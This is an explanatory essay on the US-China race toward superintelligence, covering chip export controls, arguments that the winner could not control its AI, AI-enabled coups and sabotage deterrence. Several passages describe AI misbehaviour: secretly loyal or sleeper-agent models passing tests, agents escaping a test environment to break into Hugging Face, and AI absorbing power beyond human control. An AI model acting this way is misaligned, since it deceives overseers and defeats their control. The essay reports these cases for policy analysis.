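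Another difficulty is that the lead over China belongs to several American companies that are trying to beat one another. If one of them stopped for six months, China might not catch up, but the next American company would, so someone has to make them all slow down together. Aschenbrenner's answer was the government, which he predicted would run its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Amodei asked for close cooperation between companies and governments but did not explain who would decide when to slow down.

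### DeepSeek and the argument over chips

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that it was the first to match OpenAI's o1 in public. People quickly asked whether export controls had failed. Amodei (2025) replied within days, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that they mattered more than ever.

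Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reports Dario Amodei's argument that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, for much less money. He denied that it had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But in a passage that *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reproduces, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

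Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, therefore argued that the outcome depended on whether China could buy millions of chips. If it could, both the United States and China would have highly advanced AI, and China might use its industrial base to pull ahead. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have that AI, at least for a while, and they might use it to build better AI and turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices available to us".

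Others thought the controls were backfiring. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites research finding that restrictions appear to have spurred China to replace foreign technology with its own.

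Both sides could be right. Engineers can become more efficient because of a shortage and still be limited in what they can build, and American companies can copy the efficient methods and run them on more chips. In 2026, chips were scarce even in the United States. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint and concludes that the shortage gives Washington more leverage. The strongest long-term argument against the export controls is that they could help China develop a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

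### What Washington took from the plan

In October 2022, before any of these essays appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, several officials behind the controls had worked at the same Washington research centre, and one had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Axios reporters later wrote that Biden's senior staff had privately told them every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

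*Against racing to AGI* reports that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged lawmakers to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The comparison is awkward because the United States began the original Manhattan Project partly for fear of a German bomb, but continued even after its investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

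Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety. His administration asked for comments before publishing its own plan. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan opened by saying the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared it to the race to the Moon.

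The administration still described AI development as a race, but it changed much of its plan. The Action Plan had called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. In January 2026, the government eased those controls. Applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 had previously faced a presumption of refusal. Under the new rule, officials would consider each sale individually, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

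Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that whoever reached AGI first would win the race with China, the premise that had justified the export controls on chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on Nvidia's chips than for China to develop its own chips.

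The third step, using the lead to work on safety, received the least support from officials. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down, but these officials expected the country to lose its lead if it did.

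### Is the Chinese government racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about AI race rhetoric in 2018, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the Chinese side of the current race was largely an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and says American companies are the ones racing. Transformer's article draws on a later paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

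Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry but no country could keep to itself. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

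A government can plan in secret, so its spending and behaviour matter too. A serious Chinese state project to build AGI would have to gather the country's scarce advanced chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do this. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The world's largest cloud companies spent about $256 billion in 2024, and ORF Middle East gives projections of $600 billion to $750 billion for 2026.

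In 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open-source development and for "openness, cooperation and sharing" in AI. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy the model. Encouraging this would be a strange policy for a state that expected to dominate the world with a single model. But openness also suits a country that is behind and wants customers, and China could later abandon it. OpenAI's founders, for example, privately agreed in 2016 to share less as they got closer to building AI.

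Statements by Chinese companies fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's case less well. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, the same goal as Silicon Valley's, and treated AGI as only the beginning. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is about a fifth of what the largest cloud companies spent in 2024 alone.

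Other Chinese researchers doubt that making language models larger will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Both believe that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

The Chinese state has also taken an interest in the contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian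 Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

There is strong evidence of a broad contest over AI, chips and markets, and at least one large Chinese company openly wants superintelligence. But the evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build it first in order to dominate the world is weak. The race argument, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei made it, depends on the state trying to do this, or on a good reason to expect that it will.

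Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders would start racing once they saw how much power AI could bring, as he expected America's leaders to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears the same change but thinks that American talk of a race could cause it. Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race creates a security dilemma between the two governments. When the Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The two explanations are hard to test, because if China did start racing, both Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have predicted it. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI.

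### How far behind China is

The plan also requires a lead long enough to be useful. In January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind American models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023.

A seven-month lead is short by Aschenbrenner's own standard, since he had hoped for two years. If the United States used six of the seven months to check that its systems were safe, it would have one month left.

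Arbel and Tokson doubt that a leader in AI can get far ahead of its rivals, because they learn from what it releases. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories, capital and practical skills that are hard to copy. Most AI research spreads through papers, model outputs and researchers who change jobs.

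Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker for a model that a company never releases. A laboratory that used its best AI only to build the next one would give rivals much less to copy, although spies might still steal the model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that AI able to improve itself could create a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent one. The evidence on automated AI research is too thin to rule out such a lead.

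The same seven-month lead would also mean a far larger gap in capability if AI research sped up. The lead could therefore be comfortable or almost nothing, depending on how soon an intelligence explosion comes, if it comes at all.

### Who profits from the race with China

Many of the people who warned about China stood to gain if the US government acted on their warnings. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive had given similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, which would profit from the building programme he recommended. Transformer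 reports that the fund came to manage more than $1.5 billion.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

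Some of these interests conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it would probably gain from strict export controls. Both companies can cite the race with China, which is a good reason to check each proposal separately. For example, a critic can accept that China is a dangerous rival and still question whether beating it requires weaker copyright law.

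A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner gave reasons that outsiders can examine, and Anthropic's revenue and the size of Aschenbrenner's fund don't show that those reasons are wrong. Some of the sceptics have awkward connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

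A commercial motive justifies asking for evidence, especially when the claim concerns secrets that few people can check. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

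## 2024 to 2025: The case that winning would not bring control

The plan for beating China assumed that whoever built superintelligence first would control it. From late 2024, critics attacked this assumption. Some argued that nobody would control the winning system, so the winning country would lose along with everyone else. Others feared that a few people would control it completely, and that no court, parliament or electorate could restrain them. Progress on the first problem may make the second worse, because an AI system can make someone a dictator only if it obeys them.

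### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission that advises Congress on China called for a new Manhattan Project, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the reasons for such a project were also reasons to fear it. Corin Katzke belonged to Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman to the University of Oxford. They took no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Instead they granted what advocates of racing believe: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Their argument about control then runs as follows:

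1. Racing makes sense only if the first state gains an advantage that others cannot match. If AI improved armies gradually, as industrialization did, a rival could keep up by developing its own.
2. To have that advantage, the winner's system must overcome nuclear deterrents and also beat every other advanced AI and any plausible alliance against it.
3. A lead that large probably has to open very quickly. If it opened slowly, rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack the project.
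4. Very rapid progress is hard to control. A method that works on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to invent another.
5. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it.

The race adds to the danger because it gives each side a reason to move people and money from safety research to making its AI more capable.

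If AI research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead could become five years of progress. But if safety research did not speed up too, a control method that took six months to develop would be out of date by the equivalent of five years when it was ready.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. Katzke and Futerman say only that a gradual route to a decisive advantage is less likely than a sudden one. If export controls kept advanced chips out of China for many years, the United States might pull away at a moderate pace and have more time for safety work, which is roughly what Amodei hoped for. This slower race could be easier to control but more likely to end in war, because Chinese leaders would have years to notice that they were losing, and Katzke and Futerman think they might attack before it was too late.

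### Why a rational state might still race

A government can understand all this and still decide to build superintelligence. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement with China reduced the second risk to 5%, the United States would hold back.

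Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather refrain if it expected the other to refrain too. They illustrate it with invented values, which give one state these results:

| This state's choice | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 2 because the racer may provoke a war, lose control of its system or lose its own democracy. If the state thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Refraining is better when

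10*p* > 1 + *p*,

which means when *p* is above one ninth. Each state needs only about 11% confidence in the other, so inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections too, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They admit that this would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

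But the result depends on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the United States to keep control of superintelligence and use it well will choose a number like 12. The dispute is over what winning would bring, and the game takes each side's belief about that as an input.

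### Aguirre: AI that absorbs power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, doubts that superintelligence would give its owner power. In "Control Inversion" (2025), he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will act less and less like a tool that adds to its user's power and will instead "more and more absorb power" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). On this view, winning the race would determine only which country or company introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

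Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already singled out the same combination of capability, generality and autonomy. AI systems at the time might be highly capable in one field, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous within a limited scope. A system that matched the best humans in all three could replace people outright.

Aguirre uses "control" to mean that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He separates this from alignment, because an AI might have exactly the same goals as its makers and still act too fast for them to follow or correct.

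He illustrates the problem by imagining a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for what feels like eight hours, 400 hours pass at the office. Her staff mean well, but they cannot wait for her, so they find ways to run the company without her until she is in charge in name only. Jack Clark, whose company, Anthropic, is in the race, found this "quite persuasive" and thought such arguments were getting harder to rebut.

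Competition would make people hand over decisions sooner. In the scenario that *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) presents as most likely, companies and governments delegate even high-level decisions to AI agents, because the agents are cheaper and more reliable than people and rivals are using them too. Some agents become so deeply involved in power grids and financial systems that they are hard to switch off.

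The slow executive might get help from other AI systems that run as fast as the company and watch it for her. She would have to trust these systems without being able to follow them either, but she could at least use several to check one another. Aguirre accepts that control might be possible in theory if developers proved mathematically that their systems would stay within limits and extended the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require companies to reverse almost all their current priorities. His case therefore depends more on a prediction that competitors will not take the time than on control being impossible in principle.

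### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In October 2024, Max Tegmark answered Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies with the essay *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he wrote, but he called the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively as soon as either finished. He also thought that if the West raced, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners.

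Tegmark's case depends on the prediction that somebody will build AGI before anybody knows how to control it. He had run a safety research group at MIT since 2017 and saw no solution coming in time. He wrote that much of what companies called alignment was training a model not to say bad things, which might leave any harmful goals in place. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

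He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he would accuse it of lying, because the company would be better off if its competitors could control their AI too. But a company might keep its methods secret to avoid helping rivals catch up. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work also speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

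One reader suggested that the real disagreement was about which disaster was more likely. The reader guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. These are a stranger's guesses, but they show how two people could agree that AI might escape control and still disagree about racing, for the same reason as in Katzke and Futerman's example of 10% and 20%.

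Tegmark proposed building "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for aircraft and medicines. A developer of AGI would have to show a very low probability of failure before building it, as makers of jet engines do before selling them. The United States and China could then press other countries to adopt the same rules.

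However, a government that believes it can control AGI has little selfish reason to apply such a standard strictly to its own project. Tegmark's alternative therefore works best once the leaders of both countries agree with him about the danger.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most extreme version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI safety, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

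Developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well in training, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it will pursue in very different conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They similarly expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody chose. They argue that it could destroy people without hating them, by using the resources people depend on for something else. If it is much more capable than people, they expect people to lose the conflict and have no chance to try again.

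If this is right, it doesn't matter whether the United States or China finishes first. But the argument holds only if training is almost certain to produce the wrong goals and people can't discover the error in time. Developers can inspect an AI and correct it along the way, which nobody did with human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that tests on a weak system cannot show what a much stronger one will do once it no longer needs human approval.

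*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects a different step. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AGI with the wrong goals would be unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, and would more probably cooperate with them or avoid them. This may hold for AI roughly as powerful as humanity, since each side would have something to lose in a fight. It is less likely to hold for a system strong enough to defeat every army in the world, which is the kind that advocates of the race expect it to produce.

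### Spending a lead on safety

Tegmark has since described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, so they would rather their own side built it first. One way they can answer the fear of losing control is to say that their side could get far enough ahead to slow down near the end. Aschenbrenner, for example, imagined using six months of a two-year lead to check that the AI was safe.

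Katzke and Futerman think such a lead would be hard to use. A rival has the strongest reason to attack when it knows it is far behind. It has less reason if it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no months to spare. The leader would also have to recognize the danger and stop voluntarily. By 2025, several of the American officials who most wanted a lead said slowing down was the greater risk.

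This reply is consistent with the case for getting ahead, but it weakens the case for finishing first, because it implies that the leader should stop before building superintelligence if it cannot show that its system is safe. A government that accepts the reply must be prepared to take the lead and then hold off building superintelligence for as long as the safety work takes.

### Using AI to align AI

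The second answer is that AI can do much of the safety research. OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced that it would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. Each generation of AI would help align a slightly stronger successor. An intelligence explosion would be less frightening if safety research sped up as much as the rest of AI research.

But some of the work might not speed up. If half of a six-month safety project consists of people checking the results, and AI does the other half ten times faster, the project still takes 3.3 months. In that time, AI advancing at ten times the old pace would make 33 months' worth of ordinary progress. People could let AI do the checking too, but then they would have to trust the systems they were trying to check. They would also gradually lose the expertise to notice faults, as Chan and colleagues warn.

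This plan doesn't require anyone to be first. Developers could use the AI they already have for safety research during a pause. And if AI made alignment easy, it would make it easier for China too, so a Chinese victory would be less likely to end in a loss of control. The remaining reason to beat China would be fear of what its government would do with an obedient system.

Michael Nielsen thinks the emphasis on alignment misses the fundamental danger, which is the power that superintelligence would confer. Superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier to create even if no AI ever escaped its makers' control, because an aligned system could still help someone who wanted to build a terrible weapon.

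### How a few people could seize power with AI

Aschenbrenner feared that obedient robots would free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and police. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organization Forethought applies the same reasoning to established democracies, including the country that wins the race. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are best placed to carry out such a coup.

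A head of state might openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Forethought imagines a crisis in which the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the military rushes to deploy them. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state's orders but never specify which takes priority when they conflict. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Because AI could also do the work of civil servants and other workers, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer stop the government from functioning.

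An executive could do something similar in secret. In one scenario, a company has replaced most of its engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction from management. The chief executive tells the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Years later, the army buys military systems descended from them. The systems pass every test, then help him carry out a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Detecting one would be especially hard if the company's technology were far ahead of the inspectors'.

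A small group could also keep the best AI for itself, perhaps citing security. Forethought estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, an AI company in 2030 could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies, each working five times as many hours as a person. That would equal 5 billion to 50 billion workers, with nobody among them to alert the press. The copies might design new weapons, hack into the army's robots or find weaknesses in the constitution. The group would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

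All of these routes require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. The 2030 estimate depends on a level of efficiency that nobody had reached. But coups are a danger even if developers solve alignment, because AI systems could be aligned to one person.

A coup could also end with no human in control. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them. They could not easily use people to keep it in check while it did so, which, the reader argued, would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power.

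### What winning could do to a democracy

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stays liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. A system that gave the country a decisive advantage over every foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over other Americans. Aschenbrenner relied on the wisdom of the Framers, but the Framers divided power among branches of government that could resist one another. A president, company or agency with superintelligence might no longer have to fear resistance.

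Power over foreign armies does not always bring power at home. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Supreme Court could still stop President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952. Nuclear weapons are of little use for governing one's own country. Superintelligence would be different if, as Forethought expects, it could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and lawyers. The danger to democracy therefore depends on how widely the government uses it.

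As a possible safeguard, Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Deciding on those principles would take public debate and technical work, and a race leaves little time for either. A project hurrying to beat China would also have to work in secret. If no effective limits are possible, they write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism", even though the race was supposed to prevent despotism.

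People in other countries would have even less protection. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", meaning from a world of independent states to one ruled by a single state. Even if elections still restrained the American government, most of the people under its power could not vote in them.

### Companies that check one another

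Perhaps nobody would gain so much power if several companies had comparable AI. Musk and Altman had hoped for something like this in 2015, when they wanted a laboratory to rival Google. Forethought agrees that competition helps, because a coup is significantly more likely if one project is far more powerful than the others. It advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI projects unless needed to reduce other risks. It also wants AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties, let several independent groups test whether the models follow their written rules, and have security that works even against senior executives.

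Forethought still sees a serious risk if several companies are about equally capable. Executives and officials could misuse their positions in any of them, and a president might be able to give orders to all of them. The companies' capabilities could also become unequal quickly. If one company automated its research a few months before the others, an intelligence explosion might put it too far ahead for them to catch up.

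Rivalry can also make it harder to control the AI. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that if competitors are using superintelligence freely, a company or country may have to do the same or lose. People who insist on approving each decision would then be at a disadvantage.

This reply also weakens the case for racing. If companies with similar AI can restrain one another, then building superintelligence first does not automatically bring a decisive strategic advantage, and coming second to China would be less terrible. A defender of racing could answer that American companies share laws and courts, while the United States and China do not. That distinction is fair, but safety would then depend on the courts remaining strong enough to restrain companies that owned the most powerful technology in the world.

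### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI will give anyone so much power. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Developers may improve AI methods quickly, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and organizations take longer still to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it.

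Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea that intelligence leads directly to power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment and point out that people gained most of theirs from technology, not from better brains. AI tools would therefore make people more powerful too. They would control AI with ordinary methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access, none of which requires a complete solution to alignment. They think restricting AI to a few trusted developers would be a mistake because it would concentrate power.

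Other academics are more dismissive. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, likens talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. The comparison describes how some people talk about AI, but it does not show that they are wrong about what AI can do. In NYU's *AGI's ETA*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction and worries more that people will leave too much of their thinking to machines.

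Narayanan and Kapoor have stronger reasons, because new technologies have spread slowly. Their argument is weaker where an AI does not have to spread far. A company can use its best system to improve its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it, and a government in a crisis might give military AI more freedom than it would normally allow. Their confidence in ordinary limits on access also looks less justified since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face. But particular safeguards failed in that case, and better ones might have contained the agents.

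If they are right, they have answered critics who fear a loss of control, but they have also removed the main reason to race, which is the vast power superintelligence is supposed to give. *Against racing to AGI* argues that losing the race would be much less frightening if the winner did not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A defender of racing must therefore show that superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide the contest, that it would arrive slowly enough for people to keep it under control, and that the winners' own institutions could restrain them. All of this could be true, but arguing that AI is less powerful than people fear does not help to establish it.

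### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, while the proposed prohibition had no end date. It covered only superintelligence, and the institute wanted companies to keep building controllable tools for medicine and other fields.

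The signatories came from unusually varied backgrounds. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Andrew Yao, the Chinese Turing Award winner, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

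It published a poll of Americans at the same time. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since people can oppose unregulated development and still want their country to win.

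Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. It would still work as a ban until scientists reached a consensus, and the Statement does not explain how to measure that consensus. Yudkowsky and Soares could sign it expecting the prohibition to last for decades, while someone more optimistic could expect it to end in a few years.

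The main criticism was about China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026). The Statement does not ask any country to stop alone, but it also doesn't say who should impose the prohibition or how to apply it to countries that refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* accepts that governments will stop only if stopping serves their own interests, and argues that it would if they considered the loss of control harmful enough.

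## 2025 to 2026: Sabotage, war and when stopping serves each side

A country that is losing the race to superintelligence can steal the leader's models, damage its data centres or go to war. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers asked what rivals would do to a country that was about to win, and whether both sides might do better to stop.

### Threatening to break a rival's AI

In March 2025, two months after his newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War", Alexandr Wang published a strategy paper warning against a government project to win the race to superintelligence outright. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

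Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into power over everyone else. If each side expected sabotage, neither would try to gain that power. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

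A state trying to stop a rival's project would escalate in steps, starting with spying. Next it might sabotage the project in secret, for example by recruiting an insider to tamper with training data or by having hackers spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. Bombing the data centre would come after that, and a wider conflict would come last.

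Sabotage is possible because frontier AI is easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, pointed out that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down.

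The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Rivals would have reason to stop it because the country running it might succeed and dominate them, or might lose control of the result and endanger them too. Even its allies would have reason to stop it because of the risk of losing control.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that governments could make this standoff less dangerous by building data centres far from cities, telling one another which projects would provoke an attack, and letting inspectors confirm that other projects are harmless. They thought these measures more realistic than the two main alternatives. They argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be visible from space and would invite sabotage, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want many of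 the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Critics of MAIM doubted that a state would know when to act. David Abecassis of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier trigger if it proved faster.

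An earlier trigger would be harder to define because companies are automating their research gradually. The 26% share that Anthropic reported for August 2026 is well short of a recursion, but there is no obvious threshold between it and 60% or 90%. A foreign intelligence service would also have to estimate the figure from outside the company.

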